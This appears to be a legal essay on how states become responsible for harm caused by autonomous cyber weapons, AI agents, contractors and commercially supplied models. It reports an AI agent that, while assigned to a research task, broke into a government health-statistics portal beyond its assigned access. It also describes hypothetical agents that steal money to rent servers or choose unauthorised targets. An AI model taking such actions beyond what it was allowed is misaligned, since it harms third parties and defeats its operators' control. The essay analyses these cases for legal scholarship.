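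An official's act counts as the state's only if the official acts "in that capacity". According to Haataja, an official who seizes money under customs powers meets this condition, but one who takes a bribe for personal profit without any show of authority does not.

This limit may not apply in war. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to the conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that the article repeats a provision of the 1907 Hague Convention almost word for word. It contains no phrase like "in that capacity", and commentators such as Frits Kalshoven conclude that it covers even what soldiers do as private individuals. Kalshoven reasons that in wartime it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially. On this reading, a tribunal would not have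 to ask whether Caire's killers wore uniform.

Not everyone accepts this reading, but the Articles allow for it because, under Article 55, they give way to special rules. Article 91 is narrower than Article 4 in other respects. It concerns breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and the term "armed forces" would not normally include a civilian intelligence agency.

### Software that surprises its makers

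Haataja tests these rules on two very different programs. One is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's computers were not connected to an outside network, so the worm's makers had to build everything it needed into the code, and they knew in advance how it would behave. It spread, identified its target equipment, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the staff normal readings. Investigators believe it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

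The other program is Mayhem, which won the 2016 contest for "cyber reasoning systems" held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each contestant also had to keep its own software running efficiently, and a patch can slow software down or break it, so patching a flaw was not always the best move. Mayhem estimated the probability that an opponent was exploiting the flaw, and it adjusted the probability at which it would apply a patch as the situation changed. Its developers had written the goal and the techniques, but its decisions about patching often surprised them.

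An armed force that released software like Mayhem into an enemy network could not predict which flaws it would exploit, or in what order. Haataja treats such software exactly like Stuxnet for the purposes of attribution. Attribution depends on whether the official acted in an official capacity, not on whether the software exceeded its instructions. The people who bought, designed, programmed and released the software all worked for an organ of the state, so their conduct is the state's, whether they used the software for attack or defence.

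Suppose the program in the invented case had learned during its two days in the network. It might have identified a second database product that the enemy army used, one the engineers had never heard of, and wiped the medicine supplier's records because the supplier used it too. Nobody in the unit would have foreseen this. That could help the officer in a criminal trial and affect whether the state had broken a rule on precautions, but the wiping would still be the state's act because the unit released the program as part of its official work.

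### Whether attribution needs a cause

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, doubts that attribution is always so simple. The Articles and their commentary refer throughout to persons, individuals, agents and groups made up of people. A state can act only through people, so without human conduct there is nothing to attribute. Boutin also argues that this conduct must have caused or contributed to the breach. If an operator has no real influence over what a machine does, the operator's conduct is a poor basis for attribution, and a lawyer has to look for another person's conduct.

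Boutin looks for it in four situations:

- An operator uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the scene directly. The operator's own conduct is enough.
- An air-defence system fires by itself once someone has activated it. The operator may be able to abort but has little time and little idea of what is happening. Boutin therefore relies on the commanders or politicians who decided to deploy the system and set its limits.
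- A program recommends targets and an operator accepts or rejects them. If the operator cannot really assess the recommendations, the relevant conduct is that of the people who chose to adopt the program.
- A future AI is so advanced that people regard it as independent, perhaps even sentient, and it develops beyond human control. Here Boutin thinks the link to any human conduct could be "too vague and weak".

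For this last situation, Boutin considers Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The AI would be the state's agent, with no human needed in between. But Boutin is uneasy about this idea because it would support the claim that AI systems have moral agency or legal personality. Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

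Gaeta rejects the causal step. Roberto Ago, whose reports were the basis for the Commission's attribution rules, called attribution a "normative" operation that had nothing to do with natural causality. He drew on earlier jurists such as Dionisio Anzilotti, who held that an act belongs to a state because a legal rule assigns it there. The Commission accepted this view, and its commentary separates attribution from a mere finding of factual cause. Attribution depends on whether a person was performing a function of the state, not on whether that person brought about the breach. If members of the armed forces deploy a weapon, the whole attack is therefore the state's act, including any strikes they did not intend. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) similarly argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but poses no special problem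 for state responsibility.

Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent. Boutin traces the air-defence system's shot to the decision to deploy the system, but somebody must also decide to deploy the most advanced AI. If the decision to deploy is a sufficient cause of the shot, it is hard to see why it would not also be a sufficient cause of whatever the AI does. And if such a loose link is enough, requiring a cause adds nothing.

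The underlying worry is about evidence, because armed forces already disclose very little about their attacks. If attribution depended on what caused a strike, a government could blame an unlawful one on software that nobody can explain, and deny that the strike was its act. Gaeta considers it dangerous even to entertain the possibility.

Gaeta's legal argument is stronger than Boutin's, but Gaeta overstates their disagreement. Gaeta describes Boutin's fourth situation as the use of weapons that an operator cannot override. Boutin was writing about speculative machines there, and put weapons that work fully autonomously after activation in the second group, where attribution caused no difficulty. So the two agree on the result for every weapon that exists today. They also agree that a state acts only through people. Gaeta considers launching the attack to be the human act, and includes in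 it what the weapon then does, much as firing a missile includes the missile's flight.

Causation is harder to leave out of the analysis when nobody deployed the system. Suppose a self-copying program escapes from a military laboratory during a test and shuts down a hospital abroad. Gaeta's formula does not directly apply because there was no deployment, and Gaeta accepts that causation is difficult when a violation results from a failure to act. Haataja's approach is more useful here because it also treats the work of developers and programmers as the state's conduct. The question would then be whether their carelessness breached an obligation, and some obligations require a causal link to the damage. Boutin argues, independently of the dispute with Gaeta, that a state can breach its obligations while it is still developing or buying an AI system.

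Taking people out of an operation can leave a legal gap when a rule applies to a particular person. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make the masters of their ships help people in distress, and lawyers are debating what happens to that duty when a ship has no master aboard. Gaeta contrasts this example with the rules on prohibited attacks, which bind the parties to the conflict directly, so a state cannot avoid them by leaving a post empty.

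### A machine as a "person or group"

Article 8 applies to a "person or group of persons", whereas Articles 4 and 5 also refer to an "entity". Haataja reads Article 8 broadly, because its commentary refers to entities as well. Haataja also notes that an earlier draft on private conduct replaced "individual" with "person" to include legal persons such as companies. But a company consists of people, as Boutin observes of all the collective bodies in the Articles. Because a program does not, it is not a "person" under Article 8 unless some law makes it a legal person.

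Treating it as one could also leave victims worse off. Boutin suggests that Article 7 might cover an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. Gaeta replies that it does not, because Article 7 applies to organs and others who exercise public authority, not to those whose conduct is the state's only under Article 8. According to Haataja, a narrower rule governs their unauthorised conduct: the state answers for it if it was really incidental to the mission, but not if it was clearly beyond it. A government could then argue that its own malfunctioning weapon had gone clearly beyond its mission, an argument it does not have under Article 4. The theory was meant to prevent a gap in responsibility, but it would create one for the kind of behaviour that worries people about autonomous weapons.

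Haataja thinks the argument would fail anyway, because software cannot act contrary to its programming and so everything it does is incidental to its mission. Software does always follow its code, but a program that takes orders in ordinary language may run its code perfectly and still do what the officer has just forbidden. A court would then have to decide whether the "instructions" were the code or the officer's order, unless it treated the program as a tool and applied Article 4 to the officer.

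Gaeta also discusses Guarino's 2013 proposal to recognise autonomous programs as state agents in their own right and to require signatures or watermarks in their code to identify them. Intelligence services are unlikely to comply, because they take great trouble to hide who wrote their malware.

### Private use, accidents and theft

An official who uses the state's computers for private crime does not normally act for the state. Haataja gives a harder example, in which an official in the country behind Stuxnet disobeys orders and changes the worm so that it also attacks a nuclear plant in a third country and an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. The attack on the competitor looks private, but the worm and the servers that direct it are official. Haataja suggests that infrastructure which investigators already associate with a state can make an act look official,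 as uniforms and barracks did in the Caire case. The injured state would then probably see both attacks as official.

Appearance is an awkward test for secret operations, because a competent intelligence service tries to hide its identity. An officer's crime should not count as private just because the officer concealed the link to the state. It would make more sense to ask what means the office supplied. Caire's killers could use a barracks because they were soldiers, and the official in Haataja's example could use Stuxnet because of the job. By that test, both attacks are attributable to the state, while an official who ran ordinary ransomware from a home computer would be acting privately. An outsider who convincingly imitates a state's servers does not make the state responsible under Article 7, which applies only to someone who is an organ or exercises public authority.

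A state might instead accept that the attack was its act and plead force majeure, which excuses a breach. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) allows this plea only if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or the state had assumed the risk. Gaeta considers force majeure the only such excuse that might be relevant to an unintended strike, and doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions.

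Ordinary bugs would not qualify, since the state wrote or bought the code. A force that releases a learning program knowing it will behave unexpectedly has arguably assumed that risk. The plea would be more plausible if a freak electrical fault sent a well-tested weapon off course, but the force would still have to explain why it could not stop the weapon.

If an outsider steals a state's software and uses it in an attack, the attack is not attributable to the state. Haataja cites a similar example from the Tallinn Manual, in which a company makes malware for a state to use against one country and then misappropriates it to attack another. The WannaCry ransomware, which hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, spread through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost. Nayak and colleagues record that Britain and the United States attributed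 the attack to North Korea. The exploit's origin did not make the attack an American act. A state that guards its cyber weapons badly may breach a duty of its own, but it is then responsible only for that breach.

Hijacking is a harder case. Suppose enemy hackers find the database-wiping program on its second day and rewrite its target description, and it then destroys a bank's records. The destruction is better explained as the hackers' conduct, because they chose the target. A literal reading of Gaeta's formula would wrongly make the first state responsible, because one of its organs deployed the program. When a program revises its own target description, the attack can't be anyone else's conduct, so it remains the act of the state that released it.

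### Software with legal personality

A state might try to create that other person by giving its software legal personality. In 2016 a report for the European Parliament suggested considering whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Many experts objected. But legal systems have given some degree of personality to ships, temples and idols, and nothing prevents a state from doing the same for software. Haataja imagines a government that does so to blame the software for the government's own operations, much as it might turn a department into a company.

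Haataja concludes that this would not work. An entity can have a separate legal personality and still be an organ of the state. Even if the state's own law denied that the program was an organ, international lawyers could treat it as a de facto organ, provided it depended completely on the state. They would look at whether the state had created it and completely controlled it. A program that a cyber command wrote, runs on its own servers and can delete at will would easily meet this description, but an agent that rented its own servers and paid for them from its own account might not.

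Even for that agent, legal status matters less than it seems to. Some officer had to build or release the agent, and that officer's conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4, whatever the agent's status. If victims could also sue the agent, the state would still be responsible.

### A treaty clause that could narrow the law

In 2026 Nayak and colleagues proposed a treaty clause on autonomous cyber weapons, in the same paper as their score for human control. They accept that Article 4 already settles attribution when a state's own forces use such a weapon, and that the weapon's autonomy does not change this. The clause is meant to stop states from escaping liability by citing the AI's autonomy, but as drafted it might help some states escape liability.

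The clause makes a state responsible for harm caused by a system's autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human took part in any targeting decision. It exempts the state if the state proves both that the system's control score exceeded the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's "programmed operational parameters".

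These phrases most naturally refer to different limits. The authorisation is what the commander permitted, and the programmed parameters are what the engineers built. If the two limits were the same, the exception would be pointless, because the main rule would not cover an action outside them. When they differ, the results are as follows, assuming the officials acted in their official capacity.

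| What the software did | Attribution under Articles 4 and 7 | Under the proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Something the commander had authorised, within its programmed limits | Act of the state | State responsible |
| Something the commander had authorised, outside its programmed limits | Act of the state | State responsible, unless it proves that the control score exceeded the threshold |
| Something the commander had not authorised, within its programmed limits | Act of the state | Not covered |
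| Something outside both limits | Act of the state | Not covered |

The medicine supplier's database probably belongs in the third row. The commander would have authorised an attack on the enemy army's databases, but the engineers wrote a description that matched anyone who had bought the same product. The software did what they had built it to do. The clause would not cover the loss, although the attack is plainly an act of the state under the existing rules.

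Article 55 lets a special rule displace the Articles on the matters it governs, so the damage the clause could do depends on how it would fit with the general law. Where the clause does not address a case, as in the last two rows, a claimant could reasonably argue that Articles 4 and 7 still apply. The second row is more dangerous because the word "unless" suggests that the drafters meant to release the state from responsibility. A government whose well-tested weapon malfunctioned could then avoid responsibility that it would have today. Good control may show that nobody was at fault, but attribution under the Articles does not depend on fault.

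The clause also rewards a state for writing a narrow authorisation and building a broad program, because the state could then claim that whatever went wrong was outside the authorisation. It might also calculate its own score and compare it with a threshold that is lower when its planners believe the targets are unlikely to be civilian.

In another respect the clause goes further than existing law, because it refers to "harm" without mentioning a breach. Read literally, it would make the state in the invented case responsible for destroying the ten army databases, even though it may have been entitled to destroy them. There is a case for liability without a breach when a technology is especially dangerous, and Boutin thinks states should debate such liability for military AI. Military powers are unlikely to accept it just because a clause is loosely worded.

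The most valuable part of the clause is that it places the burden of proof on the state that has the logs and test reports. A better version would keep that burden, apply only to breaches of international law, and drop both references to parameters. It would also confirm that Articles 4 and 7 apply in full to autonomous systems. The control score could then be used as evidence of whether the state had taken proper precautions, but a high score would not excuse a malfunction.

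## Proxies, contractors and supplied AI models

The law treats the official conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, so no control test is needed. But governments also use contractors, criminals, universities and volunteers who hold no public office to carry out hacking. Their conduct is not normally treated as the state's. The main exceptions are when they exercise public authority, when they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts their conduct.

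A group's legal form matters little in deciding whether a state is responsible for its conduct. The test is what the group was doing for the state at the time. Kubo Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* quotes a description of a Chinese militia unit that might at the same time be a university IT department, an advertising agency, a gaming clan, a team of patriotic hackers and a crime syndicate. A state that owns an AI company outright is not responsible for what the company's agents do unless the company exercises public authority or the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result.

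### Delegated authority and later adoption

Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers a person or body that is not a state organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The usual examples are a security firm that guards prisoners under contract and an airline that carries out immigration checks. An injured state does not have to prove that the government controlled the firm, which may have had wide discretion. Under Article 7, the state that empowered the firm is responsible even if the firm broke its instructions.

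Suppose a law authorises a company to defend government networks and to disable attackers' computers. The company's agent traces an intrusion to a hospital server abroad, which the attackers had hijacked, and shuts it down, although the company's orders forbade action outside the country. The shutdown is still an act of the state. In a contrasting example from Mačák, a state hires a company for a one-off check of weaknesses in government networks, and employees use their access to attack another country. That attack is not an act of the state, because the employees had no public authority and clearly went beyond the job.

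Automation makes little difference under Article 5. The harder question is whether the state delegated public authority or merely bought a service. Breaking into foreign networks for a government looks like a public function, but if the contract is secret, it may be unclear whether any law empowered the company to do it.

Article 11 covers conduct that the state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own after the event. The leading case concerns the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini had earlier urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) thought this too general to authorise the seizure. Holding the hostages became an act of Iran once Khomeini approved the occupation and the Iranian authorities decided to prolong it.

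A state does not usually adopt a private hacking operation just by approving of it, as when a minister congratulates hackers on their worm. If the state's intelligence service takes over the worm's command servers and keeps it running, the service's own conduct is attributable to the state under Article 4 even without adoption. Clearly accepting the whole operation as its own could make the state responsible for the earlier damage too. Governments that use hackers for deniability will seldom accept an operation that clearly.

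### Nicaragua, Tadić and Bosnian Genocide

Most arguments about proxies concern Article 8, which covers private conduct under a state's instructions, direction or control. Disputes about how much control is enough draw on three judgments.

In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the rebels. It did not attribute the contras' abuses of civilians to the United States. Attribution required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, and neither the contras' heavy dependence on American aid nor the American power to cut it off amounted to such control. The Court also found that a CIA manual had encouraged the contras to act contrary to humanitarian principles, but this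 encouragement did not make their acts attributable to the United States.

The Yugoslavia tribunal faced the issue in the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes committed in 1992. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. In 1999 the Appeals Chamber decided that effective control was too strict a test for an organised military group. It required only "overall control", which exists when a state supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it does not direct each operation. Yugoslavia met this test, so the conflict was international and the Chamber convicted Tadić on further charges.

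Bosnia then relied on the looser overall control test in its own case against Serbia. In 2007 the ICJ found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It held that those forces did not depend so completely on Serbia that they were in effect its organ, and it found no proof that Serbia had instructed, directed or effectively controlled the killings. The Court refused to use overall control to decide state responsibility, though it accepted that the test might be suitable for classifying a conflict. It still found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent the genocide, so a state can be responsible for failing to prevent killings that are not attributed to it.

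Mačák argues that one cannot freely choose between the two tests in these judgments. The tribunal was classifying a war and did not need to decide when a state is responsible for private conduct. It also limited its test to groups with a military structure, which few hacking groups have. Mačák imagines a state that gives hackers its own malware and coordinates their choice of targets. This support would probably meet the overall control test but not the effective control test.

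Critics object that the strict effective control test makes it too easy for governments to avoid responsibility by acting through hackers. Mačák accepts that the test may be too strict for some online cases, but points out that a looser one would make unfounded accusations easier and could escalate a crisis. States have shown little interest in changing the test, so effective control remains the safer statement of the law.

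### Whether Article 8 contains one standard or three

Many lawyers read "direction or control" as one standard, and some treat instructions and direction as nearly the same. Mačák treats instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, relying mainly on the drafting history. A 1974 draft covered only people acting "on behalf of" a state. In 1998 James Crawford, who then led the Commission's work on the Articles, proposed "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of". The drafting committee changed "direction and control" to "direction or control" because it did not want to require both.

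On Mačák's account, a state can give instructions in a single act, by deciding on an operation and telling a subordinate group to carry it out. For example, officials might order a university's IT department to flood a particular server with traffic. Direction requires a continuing relationship in which the state guides the group, often through threats or payments, without necessarily giving an express order for each act. Control requires an even closer relationship, which must meet the ICJ's effective control test.

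The drafting history is good evidence that the Commission meant the words to differ, but it does little to clarify what "direction" means. Mačák's example is not very helpful either. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly had separate teams write parts of the worm, including teams outside government that probably did not know about the whole project. Mačák suggests that the states behind the worm directed these programmers. But if officials assembled and released the worm, the attack is already attributable to the state under Article 4, whoever wrote the parts.

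The case for a separate standard of direction is stronger when a contractor's agent works for weeks while an official reads and comments on its reports. The official may never order any particular intrusion, and may not control the work closely enough to meet the effective control test. But if the contractor needs the official's approval to be paid and adjusts the agent after every comment, "direction" describes the relationship well.

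A public appeal is usually too general to meet any of the three. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers for an "IT Army", whose Telegram channel soon had about 300,000 subscribers. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the channel's administrators post targets two or three times a week, and that an in-house team probably has links to Ukrainian defence and intelligence services. The minister's call resembles Khomeini's, but the target lists are much more specific, so attribution would depend on whether the people who post them act for the state and whether volunteers are subordinate to them. If the volunteers' computers fetched each list and attacked automatically, an official who posted a target would in effect be operating those computers, and Article 4 would fit better.

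### A broad goal and an agent that chooses the targets

Suppose an intelligence service pays a contractor to disrupt the enemy army's fuel supply. The contractor gives that goal to an AI agent and leaves it running. The agent finds a private firm that delivers fuel to both the army and ambulance stations, and wipes the firm's dispatch records. Nobody in the government or at the contractor had heard of the firm.

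The ICJ requires instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred, so a general wish to harm an enemy is not enough. But the state need not specify every detail. Mačák writes that a state that deliberately keeps its instructions vague risks the contractor interpreting them in a way that makes the state responsible. Even broadly worded instructions must still show that the state intended to authorise the unlawful conduct.

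Saito and colleagues' five-level scale can be used to describe how broad a goal is. It measures how much of an operation a person has fixed when launching the system. They built it for a different purpose, to determine when civilians take a direct part in hostilities and so lose their protection from attack. The last column below is an addition to the scale. It applies Mačák's account of instructions, assuming that the contractor passes the state's order to the agent unchanged.

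| Level | What the person fixes | What the system chooses | Whether the state's instruction covers the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing of importance | Yes |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique | Yes |
| 3 | Target | Method | Yes for harm to the target, less clearly for harm to others |
| 4 | A group of targets, or one installation | Particular targets within it, and methods | Probably, for targets within the limits |
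| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and steps | Only if the conduct was a natural way to reach the objective |

The fuel case is at level 5, and the wiping is probably attributable to the state because the service asked for sabotage of the army's fuel supply and paid to have the target supplier chosen for it. If the agent had stolen money from a bank to rent more servers, the state could argue with some force that this went beyond the mission. A general-purpose agent can also find many useful steps that are not clearly either incidental to its mission or beyond it.

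Saito and colleagues reach a more drastic conclusion about direct participation in hostilities. In their hardest case, a volunteer hacker gives an autonomous system the goal of attacking a military logistics company, launches it and has no further involvement. The usual test of direct participation requires harm "in one causal step", or an act that forms an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation. They think the hacker meets neither condition, because the system makes the decisions that cause the harm and no other human takes part. The hacker would then be treated like someone who merely makes weapons. They reject the comparison with a computer worm because a worm follows decisions that people encoded before its release, while the autonomous system makes new ones.

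This argument is much less damaging to state responsibility, because Article 8 concerns the relationship between a state and other people, not the number of causal steps. The contractor's release of the agent is human conduct, so there is no need to treat the agent as a "person", as Boutin considered doing for some future machines. The difference between a worm and an agent matters later, when a court must decide whether the instruction covered what the agent did.

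The scale also has limits for this purpose. It measures what a person gave the system, whereas Article 8 concerns what the state gave the contractor. A contractor may turn a vague order into a precise list of targets, or a precise order into a vague prompt. The levels can be hard to apply. Saito and colleagues put their volunteer hacker at level 5, although the hacker named the company to attack, which sounds more like level 4. The scale leaves out human approval during the operation, which could turn a vague order into a series of specific ones.

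### The power to start and stop

Under Tallinn Manual 2.0, effective control includes the power to start an operation's activities and to order those under way to stop. Mačák cites a similar definition from another lawyer, Stefan Talmon, which adds control over how the operation is carried out. The state must control the operation in which the wrongful acts occur, but it does not have to control each act.

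These formulas suit armed groups, which can receive new orders at any time, but they fit poorly with software that nobody can recall. Suppose a state chooses the target, supplies the intelligence and decides when its contractor releases a worm that has no stop command. Read literally, the formulas imply that the state lacks effective control because it cannot end the operation. That would reward governments for buying software without an off switch. A court would do better to ask what power the state had over the contractor, including the power to delay the release or insist on an expiry date. A state that settled these matters before the release controlled the operation, even if it could not intervene afterwards.

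The power to stop a contractor is also not enough by itself to show that a government controls what the contractor does. A government that can disconnect a contractor's servers but plays no part in choosing targets or planning attacks resembles the United States in the Nicaragua case, which could have ended its aid to the contras.

One of the Tallinn Manual's examples concerns malware that spreads to a third state. Suppose hackers under a state's effective control release a worm into an enemy's port network, and it reaches a shipping company in a neutral country. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 uses the word "incidental" in ways that seem to support opposite conclusions about attribution here. One passage excludes conduct that was "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with the operation and escaped the state's control, while another suggests attributing unauthorised conduct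 that was "really incidental to the mission".

The most sensible way to reconcile the passages is to ask whether the spread was part of how the operation worked. If the hackers built the worm to copy itself from machine to machine, its arrival at the shipping company is part of the state's operation, even though nobody wanted that victim. If one of the hackers separately sold access to the company's network, the sale is not part of the operation. If an agent breaks into the neutral company on its own initiative to reach the port, it does so to complete the mission, so the break-in should also count as the state's act if the state controlled the operation. Under the commentary, conduct under effective control remains attributable even when the group ignored particular instructions. Proving control is harder than proving an instruction, but it gives the injured state a stronger position.

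### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system with no reported instruction from any state. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. Early on 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

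OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not write to the agency responsible until 10 September. The team sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. According to the email, the agent had found a way to make the server obey instructions sent through the public interface, had read program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month, the government also did not believe that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for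 Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

On these facts, the breach was not an act of the United States. OpenAI was not exercising public authority, no report suggests that any official instructed, directed or controlled the research, and the US government has not adopted the conduct as its own. Neither the company's nationality nor any unrelated government contracts would change this.

The answer depends on who typed the request. If an intelligence officer had typed the same request into the same agent, Article 4 would make the break-in the state's act, even if the officer had expected only a web search. If the service had passed the request to a contractor who typed it in, the state would have a good defence under Article 8, because researching medical spending is lawful. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives outsiders lawful instructions does not generally assume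 the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

That rule makes sense for human contractors, who know that breaking in is illegal and can choose not to. It works less well when the contractor uses an agent that may break in whenever it meets an obstacle, because a government could then obtain stolen data without asking anyone to steal it. Mačák's point about intentional vagueness is the best reply. An official who knows that the agent broke in last time, and sends the contractor the same open-ended request again, can hardly claim that the request did not cover a break-in. But a court that followed the existing cases closely might still decline to attribute the break-in to the state, because the official knew of the risk but did not give an instruction to break in.

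### What due diligence would add

When attribution fails, Mačák suggests falling back for now on a duty of due diligence, under which a state answers for its own failure to deal with harm that private people cause from its territory. The idea comes largely from the ICJ's 1949 Corfu Channel case. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The Court added that control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew, or should have known, of every unlawful act there.

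Lawyers disagree about whether this duty binds states in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual treats it as a legal rule, but only for operations with serious adverse consequences. Most of the manual's experts did not think it obliged states to monitor networks for future attacks. In 2015, a United Nations expert group listed a similar commitment as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands regard the duty as binding, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule.

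Even if the duty of due diligence is binding, it would probably not have helped Australia. Nothing suggests that the American government knew about the agent in June, and OpenAI itself did not document the breach until almost two months later. The harm may also have been too slight. The duty would matter more if a government knew that a contractor it had hired for other work had an agent that spent weeks attacking a foreign power grid, and did nothing. The government's failure to act could then be a breach even though the attacks were not its own.

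A broader duty would require governments to make companies test their agents, monitor them and report when they go wrong. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends that Australia consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. It found the speed and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. With such a law, the government of a country where an AI company operates would learn of incidents sooner and find it harder to claim it didn't know about them. Some governments may oppose a broader duty for that reason, and others would struggle to carry it out.

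### When a state depends on a company's model

A company can also gain influence over a state. An armed force that builds its planning around a commercial AI model may find that the supplier affects what it can do. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the ability to avoid this "decision sovereignty". For them, a state has it if it keeps authority over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

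- **Policy:** which kinds of output may inform which actions.
- **Routing:** which model, fallback or human reviewer receives each task.
- **Version:** when to upgrade a model, keep the present version or go back to an earlier one.
- **Constraint:** what the system refuses to do, and when it must refer a case to someone senior.
- **Audit:** the records that show what the system did and why.
- **Action:** final approval, above all where force is involved.

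A human in the loop secures at most authority over action. Suppose a headquarters uses a commercial model to rank suspected rocket launchers, and an overnight update by the supplier causes it to rank launchers near roads lower. Officers still approve every strike, but they do not know that the list they are choosing from has changed. They have lost authority over which version of the model is used and, if only the supplier can see why the ranking changed, over auditing it too.

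Suppliers can shape military decisions in other ways without bad intent. They can write limits into a model or its terms of use, and withdraw the service or threaten to. Wei and Shu also expect officers to gradually adapt their habits and expectations to what the product will and won't do.

Their main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. In late 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data company, to provide its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025 it announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. The two sides then disagreed over Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the department treated the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute became public in March 2026, when Wei and Shu were writing, so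 their account does not cover later developments.

The dispute shows that a supplier's limits can matter enough that a government sees them as constraints on the state. That does not mean the limits were wrong. A supplier that refuses to support some kind of autonomous weapon may be the only outside check on a programme the public cannot see. Decision sovereignty concerns who sets the limits, and a state could have all six elements and still use them recklessly.

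Wei and Shu's remedy is to make models replaceable. Commercial models would analyse data and suggest options. State-owned software would assign each task to a model, apply the state's rules, keep the records and send anything consequential to a person. Their test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

This is sensible advice on procurement, but Wei and Shu did not test their conceptual design, and they withhold its inner workings as proprietary. Replacing a model is harder than replacing a part because a new model makes different mistakes, which staff would have to learn to spot. A state-owned layer can also add restrictions more easily than it can remove them, because outside software cannot simply switch off refusals that a supplier has trained into a model.

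### Dependence does not transfer responsibility

This dependence does not move legal responsibility from the state to the supplier. Wei and Shu themselves accept that the state remains legally accountable for military action. If the updated ranking leads officers to strike a clinic, the strike is an act of the state under Article 4 because its armed forces carried it out. The update may help explain the mistake, and the failure to test the update may help prove that the armed forces neglected their precautions.

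The supplier's power to withdraw the model does not make the strike the supplier's decision, much as the United States' power to cut off aid to the contras did not make their operations American. The supplier's home country also does not become responsible just because the model came from there. For example, Anthropic has reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in an espionage campaign, and Claude's American origin did not make that an American operation.

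A supplier's staff may be in a different legal position from its product. If company engineers sit in the headquarters and run the targeting software on an officer's orders, what they do there can count as the state's conduct under Article 8, or under Article 5 if the law has given them public authority. The same engineers act privately when they update the commercial version for other customers.

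A state can use a contract to shift the cost of a failure to its supplier. For example, the contract might require the supplier to reimburse any reparation the state pays after an untested update causes a wrongful strike. But the contract is not a defence to the injured state's claim.

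## When unintended effects break international law

Even when an act is attributable to a state, the state is responsible for a wrongful act only if it also breached an international obligation. If a foreign intelligence officer had been running the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the break-in would have been an act of the officer's state. But the agent mostly copied data, and lawyers do not generally regard spying as unlawful in itself. If the agent had permanently disabled the portal's servers, the state would probably have violated Australia's sovereignty, even if the officer had wanted only statistics.

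An unintended effect can turn lawful conduct into a breach, depending on the rule. Schmitt (2020) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that some rules expressly require intent, some imply it, and others require only an effect. He argues that a state can have the required intent even when its software acts alone, because the intent that matters is that of the people who program the software and decide to use it.

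### Sovereignty, intervention and the use of force

A state's operation can violate another state's sovereignty through its effects alone, if it affects the other's territory seriously enough, or if it interferes with or takes over a function that only governments perform, such as running elections or collecting taxes. Physical damage that is more than trivial is serious enough, and on the prevailing view, so is a permanent loss of function. Schmitt also includes damage that requires new parts, citing a 2012 operation against Saudi Aramco that affected 35,000 computers and required hard drives to be replaced. Interference with a governmental function violates sovereignty even without damage. For example, software that disrupts the computers of one candidate's campaign would interfere with the election even if every machine worked again the next day.

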